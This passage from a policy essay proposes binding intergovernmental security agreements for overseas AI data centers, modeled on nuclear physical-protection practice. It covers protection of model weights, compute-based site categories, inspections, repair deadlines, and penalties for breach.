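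Close allies use such powers too. In early 2025, according to press reports, Britain secretly ordered Apple to provide access to customers' encrypted cloud storage. British law bars companies from disclosing such orders. Apple stopped offering its strongest encryption to customers in Britain, and American officials publicly objected.

Apple could not simply hand over the data Britain wanted because it did not hold the keys, and model weights could be protected the same way. If the developer kept the keys in the United States and released them only to chips that passed attestation, a local operator ordered to hand over the weights could provide only encrypted files. The host government could respond by demanding changes to the system or by ordering the company to admit government technicians. The weights' security would then depend on how well the chips resisted tampering.

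Under its safeguards, the IAEA checks states' accounts of their nuclear material to detect diversion, but no such accounts exist for copies of model weights. A host state's written promise not to compel access therefore matters more for weights than for nuclear material, although it is also harder to verify.

Such a promise could still work better against legal orders than against spying. An order leaves a paper trail and people know about it, so a breach is more likely to be discovered. In countries where treaties take effect in domestic law, the company could cite the promise in court. Elsewhere, it would at least give ministers a reason to refuse their own security service's request for an order. But a government that had decided to break with Washington would ignore the promise.

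### Would certification create false confidence?

Supporters of binding standards can argue that companies left to choose will spend too little on security, because much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people. RAND similarly says that the motive for protecting weights now goes beyond commercial interest to public safety. Timing also favors binding rules, because a company can tighten its password policy in a month but can't add an enclave, shielding or new chips to a finished data center that quickly.

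Standards would also be useful even if they could not stop the most capable states. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 SL4-class operations a year, while SL5-class operations are rare even for them. A site whose weights could be stolen only by an SL5-class operation would be vulnerable to far fewer attackers.

Critics can reply that a certificate proves less than it appears to. Supplement No. 10 relied on an annual attestation based on FedRAMP High. On RAND's scale, FedRAMP High is one of many measures at SL4, so an operator could pass the annual check and remain far below that level. RAND warns that extra strength in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another, and notes that American intelligence agencies have suffered severe breaches despite heavy investment in security. Most advanced intrusions go undetected for years, so a clean record would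 be weak evidence of safety, as it is for nuclear sites.

Certification might increase the total risk of theft if it leads officials to allow more sites. Suppose an uncertified site has a 30 percent chance of having its weights stolen over some period, and certification cuts this to 10 percent. If officials then allow a model to be hosted at five certified sites instead of one uncertified site, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is about 41 percent (1 − 0.9⁵), even though each site is safer.

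A better-designed standard could address some of these objections. An annual checklist is a poor test, but RAND's SL4 already includes repeated attempts by testers to extract the weights, and the SL5 draft keeps a NIST requirement for similar tests. Like the mock attacks at nuclear sites, these tests measure whether the whole system works. A certificate could also state which class of attackers the site had withstood, so that officials would not mistake protection against criminals for protection against a state.

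Better testing would not answer the objection about the number of sites, because that risk comes from sending the weights to more places. Officials would have to decide whether to add a site separately from certifying it. For the strongest models, they could turn down a site that had passed every test, just as American law lets them refuse to approve a foreign store for separated plutonium.

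## What would a binding security agreement for AI data centers have to contain?

A binding agreement would need a promise from the host government, a written standard defining that promise, and categories that match protection to what each site holds. It would also need an inventory, a right of entry for the supplier's inspectors, deadlines for repairs, and consequences that both governments accept before the first chips arrive. Nuclear cooperation agreements offer tested wording for the promise, the standard and the consequences, but little on inventory, entry and repairs, where GAO found American practice weakest.

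No published agreement between governments contains all of these provisions for data centers. The clauses, numbers and category table in this section are illustrations, and no government has proposed them.

| Subject | Nuclear practice | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | The government guarantees adequate physical protection | The government guarantees protection of chips and weights, and undertakes not to seize the chips or compel access to the weights |
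| Standard | Protection equivalent to a stated edition of INFCIRC/225 | Protection equivalent to a stated edition of an AI standard, with test results |
| Updates | New editions apply if both governments agree | New editions apply after a set period unless a government objects |
| Categories | Type, quantity and enrichment of material | Total computing power and capability of the hosted models |
| Products | Plutonium and other material made with American fuel or reactors | Models trained or adapted on American chips |
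| Inventory | Annual reconciliation with a few partners | A list of chips by site and serial number, twice a year |
| Entry | Consultation, and visits by consent | A fixed number of visits each year, some at short notice |
| Repairs | No deadlines | Deadlines by type of fault, and a return visit |
| Breach | Right to end cooperation and demand the return of exports | A pause in deliveries, then withdrawal of model keys, then the nuclear remedies |

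### The government's promise

The main clause could read:

> The host government shall ensure that every covered site meets the standard for its category. It shall not seize covered chips. It shall not order any person to disclose, copy or alter covered model weights, or forbid any person to report such an order to the supplier government.

The first sentence follows the nuclear guaranty. A government would carry out this commitment through its own law, by licensing large data centers much as it licenses reactors. Few countries have a regulator for data center security, so the agreement would also have to require one that can enter sites and penalize state-owned operators.

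The rest of the clause restrains the host government, so it will be harder to negotiate. It needs exceptions for ordinary law enforcement. Police investigating a fraud may need an operator's customer records, and a court may have to sell a bankrupt operator's equipment. The agreement could allow both, as long as no order covers the weights and the supplier government approves whoever buys the chips.

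American law would also have to change for the requirement to last. Section 123 makes an agreement a condition of significant nuclear exports, but no statute does the same for chips, so a president could sign a data center agreement with one country and let another have the same chips on easier terms. Congress could prevent this by requiring an agreement before chips or weights go to sites in the top categories.

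### The standard and its updates

An AI agreement could specify results that a site has to demonstrate, instead of using the nuclear agreements' vague test of "equivalent" protection. For example, police would have to arrive in a drill before a test team could get through the last barrier, and the site would have to stop hired attackers from copying more than an agreed share of a dummy file of model weights.

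The agreement could update its security requirements through tacit acceptance, a procedure used in the International Maritime Organization's 1974 convention on safety at sea. Most technical amendments to that convention take effect on a set date unless enough governments object. A government can still refuse an amendment, but one that simply fails to reply doesn't delay the others. If a host country objected to an update, its existing chips would stay under the old requirements, and the supplier could withhold new chips.

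Different requirements need different timetables. Cybersecurity rules could change within 90 days. New rules on walls, shielding and tamper-resistant chips could apply only to later buildings and shipments, as ship safety rules often apply only to new ships.

### Categories by computing power and model capability

Both governments can check total processing performance (TPP) as easily as mass and enrichment, since they can calculate it from the type and number of chips. Model capability is harder to measure, but evaluators can compare models on agreed tests.

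The illustrative table below takes its lower threshold, 12 million TPP, from the November 2026 remote access rule. Its upper threshold, 253 million TPP, comes from the January 2025 Diffusion Rule. Under that rule, BIS had to receive a buyer's certification before some shipments above that amount, according to the legal news site JD Supra. At 15,800 TPP per chip, the thresholds equal about 760 and 16,000 chips.

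| Strongest model at the site | Under 12 million TPP | 12 to 253 million TPP | Over 253 million TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No closed model stronger than the best public one | Outside the agreement | Category III | Category II |
| A closed model stronger than any public one | Category II | Category II | Category I |
| A closed model that could give serious help with a biological weapon or major cyberattack if a thief removed its safeguards | Category I | Category I | Category I |

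The requirements in the bottom row are not reduced for small sites, because a copy of the weights from a small site works as well as one from a large site. Size matters in the middle row because anyone who seized a large site would get both a strong model and the chips to run it on a large scale.

The protection could build up as follows:

- Category III: inventory, location checks, customer identity checks and controlled entry.
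- Category II: also staff vetting, a guarded perimeter, limits on outbound data and yearly attack tests, at roughly RAND's SL3.
- Category I: also an armed response force, tamper-resistant chips and keys that the developer keeps at home, at roughly SL4. The supplier government would have to approve each site separately.

Suppose a cloud company in Southeast Asia has 10,000 chips of 15,800 TPP each and rents them to local businesses that run freely downloadable models. The chips total 158 million TPP, which puts the site in Category III. The main danger is that somebody resells the chips, so keeping an inventory of them matters more than fencing the site. If the company later agrees to host a closed American model stronger than any public one, the site moves to Category II, and the guards, vetting and data limits have to be in place before the developer sends the weights.

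Suppose an American developer runs its newest model at a Gulf site with 100,000 chips of 21,000 TPP each, or 2.1 billion TPP in total. Evaluators find that the model could help with a major cyberattack, so the site is in Category I whatever its size. The developer could move the site down to Category II by serving that model from the United States and keeping in the Gulf only older models, no stronger than the best public model.

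The agreement has to categorize connected sites by their combined chip count, as the rules for nuclear material do for neighboring buildings. Otherwise an operator could split 20,000 chips between two buildings to stay below the upper threshold. The November rule's definition of linked data centers would work here.

Fixed TPP thresholds go out of date as chips improve. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, calculated that an allowance equal to 50,000 H100 chips would cover only about 13,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or about 6,400 of the chips it expected in 2027. If the company in Southeast Asia replaced its 10,000 chips with the same number of chips four times as fast, it would have 632 million TPP and move to Category II. Plutonium thresholds don't have this problem, because 2 kilograms is as dangerous now as it was in 1980.

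The thresholds should not rise automatically as chips get faster, because AI methods also become more efficient. The same computing power can do more each year, which is an argument for lowering the thresholds. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) expect technical thresholds to be imperfect but workable if governments monitor and renegotiate them. Governments could do this in an annual review. The line between the first two rows moves without a review whenever someone publishes a stronger model.

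### Models made on exported chips

A model that a company in the host country trains on American chips is the AI counterpart of plutonium produced in an American-supplied reactor. The host country will object that the data, engineers and electricity were its own.

A duty to protect such models is easier to accept than American control over their use, because the owner already wants to prevent theft. The agreement could require the same security for every model in the lower two rows, whoever trained it, and give the United States no say in how the owner uses or sells it. But if a local company makes a model by adapting American weights, the American developer could reasonably insist on controlling it, because a thief who steals the adapted version gets most of the original.

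A host that found the security duties expensive could escape them by publishing a model's weights. CSIS observed that the Diffusion Rule gave countries a similar reason to publish, because it controlled the weights of advanced models trained on American hardware unless the owner published them. An agreement could require consultation before anyone publishes a model in the bottom row, though a host might see even this as interference.

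Defining which hardware the agreement covers is simpler. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule applies to American chips even after a foreign manufacturer builds them into its own servers, and an agreement could use the same test.

### Inventory, entry and repairs

The inventory clause could copy the twice-yearly counts in Supplement No. 10, but the operator would send the list to both governments so that the host's customs service could compare it with its own export records. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests a workable order for adding further measures: unique identifiers and a chip registry first, then chain of custody and random audits, then security features on the chips.

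The agreement would give inspectors a right of entry and set a minimum number of visits. They might visit Category I sites twice a year, Category II sites once a year, and a random sample of Category III sites. Some visits would come at 48 hours' notice. The U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already has an export control officer in the United Arab Emirates, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), and that officer could take part.

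Inspectors also need to talk to employees. Scher and Thiergart recommend interviews and whistleblower programs, which can uncover many kinds of violation and have long precedents. The host would have to promise not to punish people who report a problem. That promise could matter a great deal to foreign workers whose visas depend on their employer.

Repair deadlines would depend on the fault:

| Fault | Deadline | Protection in the meantime |
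|---|---|---|
| Signs that someone is copying weights | 1 hour | Developer withdraws the keys |
| Broken alarm or camera | 3 days | Extra guards |
| Inadequate vetting or guard numbers | 60 days | Escorts for unvetted staff |
| Weak wall or barrier | 12 months | Guards closer to the servers |

A return visit within 30 days of the repair deadline would confirm that the data center had fixed the problem. When nuclear sites failed a security visit, American teams often took five years or more to return.

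### Consequences

Governments hesitate to end cooperation because the penalty is so severe, so the agreement needs smaller penalties that take effect without a political decision. If an operator missed a repair deadline, deliveries to that site would stop until inspectors confirmed the repair. If the host refused to let inspectors in, deliveries to the whole country would stop. The developer could withdraw its keys from any site where the weights were in danger.

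If the host seized a site or ordered the handover of weights, the nuclear remedies would apply, including the right to demand the chips back in exchange for their fair market value. CSIS put the cost of 50,000 H100 chips at roughly $1.25 billion, and few agencies have that sum ready for an emergency. Insurance could help with the losses. The US International Development Finance Corporation, a government lender, insures investors against expropriation and conflict. An agreement could require owners of Category I sites to buy such insurance, and the premiums would indicate how much insurers trusted the host.

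The United States would have to accept limits too. A nuclear cooperation agreement does not oblige it to sell anything, and a host might reasonably hesitate to build its economy around chips on the same terms. Washington could promise not to block deliveries or disable chips on security grounds while the host complies. Without that promise, the host would give up some control over its territory with no assurance that it could get the chips or keep using them.

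### Who could write the standard

AI has no international document like INFCIRC/225, and three kinds of body could write one.

National agencies could start soonest, but host governments may resist a purely American document such as the NIST catalog. Cooperation among national AI safety institutes would reduce that problem. According to Belfield, 10 countries and the European Union agreed in 2024 to form a network of these institutes, though neither the United Arab Emirates nor Saudi Arabia was included. The institutes mostly test models, so they would be better at placing a model in the right row of the category table than at specifying fences and guard forces.

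The SL5 Task Force has the most detailed draft for protecting model weights, but it would need to add lower security levels for commercial data centers, and officials from host countries would need to help write them.

A new institution could have the most legitimacy, but it would take the longest to create. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would set standards, monitor compliance and share the benefits of AI. It would grow out of the institutes' network and the international AI summits. Belfield compares this with a proposed alternative, a body that would certify whole countries instead of inspecting companies and sites. Nuclear security uses both methods, since the NRC judges a country's overall system and the visiting teams judge sites. A data center agreement would need both, because a competent regulator can still overlook a badly guarded building.

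The IAEA opened in 1957 but did not issue its first recommendations on physical protection until 1972. Aarne and Petrie expect an international body for AI hardware to start with a "better-than-nothing interim standard" based on existing technology. The first data center agreement could likewise start with its own annex, as the 1988 agreement with Japan did, and replace it once an international document exists. The body drafting that document would not need inspectors or a treaty, because the agreements would make its text binding.

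Governments that already cooperate on AI hardware could sponsor the drafting. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on AI supply chains under Pax Silica, an American-led initiative. The declaration sets up five working groups to coordinate the protection of strategic technologies and critical infrastructure but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) points to open questions about how the signatories will pay for and monitor their commitments.

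### Published proposals

The most detailed recent list of security terms comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, which wrote it for the government's program to promote AI exports. Companies in the program would submit security plans, certify who will use the hardware, keep it at an approved location, report changes of ownership, and let BIS audit the site and see its records at any time. In high-risk countries, they would also have to meet the American standards that Supplement No. 10 used and include location checks on the chips. Nearly all these duties fall on companies, though IFP also suggests requiring foreign partners to act against chip smuggling to receive the exports.

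Proposals for the Gulf deals are more general. The American Security Project wants the deals to require compliance with American cybersecurity standards and reporting on security measures. To enforce them, it wants Congress to raise the BIS budget from $171 million to about $303 million. The Middle East Institute (2026) asks the Commerce Department to publish the security requirements it set for G42 and Humain, so that other companies know what to expect. The New Lines Institute (2026) recommends a multitier framework for chip security with the United Arab Emirates.

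In early 2026, Alper and Nellis reported for Reuters that a draft US rule might require countries wanting 200,000 chips or more to invest in American data centers or give security guarantees. Saif Khan of IFP said the draft would help prevent chip diversion but was too broad, and that officials might use it as leverage over allies, according to The American Bazaar. A particular weakness was that a country could have avoided giving security guarantees by investing instead.

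Other writers want agreements on AI development itself. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which a country could import advanced chips only if the International AI Agency had certified that country's AI regulation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a full draft of a pact led by the United States and China. Inspectors would verify compliance by tracking chips and checking their use.

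These proposals seldom use nuclear physical protection as a model. IFP's list makes no nuclear comparison. Belfield borrows from IAEA safeguards and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which cover how states use nuclear technology, rather than from the rules on guarding it. The policy literature therefore has ambitious plans for a world agency and advice on what to ask of companies, but little on a host government's duties toward a data center whose valuable equipment belongs to someone else.

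### Sovereignty and reciprocity

IFP reports that many governments want American technology but fear dependence on it, and that some commentators call the American approach "AI colonialism". CSIS warned that countries under heavy restrictions could slowly drift away rather than rebel openly, and build a less advanced AI industry outside American control.

An agreement can address part of this objection. The host's regulator would handle daily enforcement, and the guards and police would be the host's own. The host would also gain written limits on what Washington may do, which it lacks under export rules that BIS can change at any time. Hosts must also trust the chips that enforce the agreement. Aarne and Petrie suggest an open design that experts from several countries review, so that no government can hide a back door in it.

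Reciprocity is more awkward for the United States, because the Department of Energy and the NRC resisted access rights in nuclear agreements partly to keep foreign inspectors out of American sites. But since 1980 the United States has allowed the IAEA to inspect civilian nuclear facilities that have no direct national security significance, and international inspectors visit American chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

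A clause giving each side access to sites that hold chips it supplied would be formally reciprocal and would place little burden on the United States, since the Gulf states supply none. But Taiwan manufactures most of the world's advanced chips and could ask for the same access to American data centers, so the drafters would have to define the supplier as the government that licensed the export. If a partner still thought the clause one-sided, the United States could open a few commercial sites to the partner's inspectors.

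### Secrecy and cost

Inspection reports on data centers would interest spies and armed forces because they would show where the chips are, how many guards are on duty and which transformers matter most. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with a similar problem through "managed access", which lets a host cover equipment, log off computers and limit inspectors to agreed rooms as long as it can show compliance by other means. At a data center, inspectors could watch a drill without learning which threat the host had planned for, and a cryptographic check could show that a chip is present without revealing what it computes.

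Protection looks inexpensive compared with the chips. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) estimates that data centers in the United States need an extra $2 billion in cyber and physical defenses by 2030, at most 0.4 percent of the $500 billion or more they need in extra computing capacity. Protecting a Category I site abroad, with its own police post, would cost far more than the average.

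Inspections would need few people. If a team of five visited each of 50 sites twice a year for five days at a time, the visits would take 2,500 working days a year, or about 13 full-time inspectors at 200 days each. Even if preparation and travel tripled the work, about 40 inspectors would be enough. Finding enough people with both security clearances and knowledge of AI hardware may be harder than paying them.

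### Buyers who turn to China

A host that dislikes the terms cannot realistically equip a large data center with Chinese chips at present. IFP cites estimates that China made between 200,000 and 805,000 AI chips in 2025, and puts American companies' output at about 11 million. Even the higher Chinese figure is about 7 percent of the American one, and Chinese companies want more chips than that. Belfield also points out that many steps in the AI supply chain depend on one to three companies, while each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has at least six manufacturers.

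Small buyers have more choice. Chinese companies sell boxes with chips and an open model already installed. IFP found a 16-chip box that its makers advertise in nearly 70 countries, though they may not have sold any abroad. Most such buyers would fall outside the agreement under the illustrative categories, which exclude sites with fewer than about 760 chips and no strong closed model.

The American advantage may not last, which is a reason to negotiate early. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* argues that the United States should use its position now to win concessions from the Gulf states, including limits on their investment in Chinese AI. Each such demand uses up bargaining power that could be used to secure inspections, so security terms would have a better chance in an agreement that dealt with little else.

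### Compared with the alternatives

| Arrangement | Who has the duty | Main advantage | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| License conditions | Exporter and recipient company | BIS can impose them quickly and alone | No duty on the host government |
| Contracts | Operator | Developers and chipmakers can set detailed terms | A court cannot easily make a government leave a site |
| American operators only | American company | No foreign owner to resell the chips | Seizure, local legal orders and attack |
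| Work kept at home | American company | The weights never enter another country | Uses scarce American electricity; hosts may object |
| Security agreement | Host government | Police, prosecutors, inspectors and official restraint | Slow to negotiate, and the host can break it |

License conditions are the strongest alternative to a binding agreement because they already exist, but they can change with American politics. BIS published the November remote access rule under its own name, but BIS (2026) says that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. A company can adjust to such changes, but a foreign government is unlikely to pass laws and train a response force to match conditions that may be gone in a year.

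Contracts suit the technical details. A developer can forbid an operator to move model weights, require it to provide logs, and end the service after a breach. These terms would be useful under any arrangement, and a security agreement could require contracts to include them.

IFP prefers American-run cloud services to chip sales in countries that are not close allies, because the operator can check customers, keep records and cut off access. The United States is already moving partly in that direction with its July 2026 rule for the United Arab Emirates, which mostly favors American companies but also approved two Emirati ones. American operation would prevent much of the diversion that middlemen have carried out, but it would not stop a host government from seizing the data center.

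A "data embassy" would address that danger more directly by placing a site or its data under another country's jurisdiction. Estonia has kept copies of government databases in Luxembourg on these terms since a 2017 agreement, which bars the Luxembourg authorities from entering without permission. Just Security notes that commentators have suggested the idea for the Gulf, but it is unknown whether American officials have taken it up or local partners would agree. Estonia's site is tiny and holds Estonia's own records. A host may be much less willing to give up jurisdiction over a gigawatt campus that serves its own banks and ministries.

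Negotiating capacity also limits how many agreements are possible. IFP says that the US government spent a year of intensive high-level work on its AI agreements with the United Arab Emirates and could not do the same with dozens of countries. Agreements should therefore be reserved for the few countries that will host Category I and II sites, with license conditions for the rest. If the licenses used the same standard as the agreements, a country that later wanted to host stronger models would already have some operators that met it.
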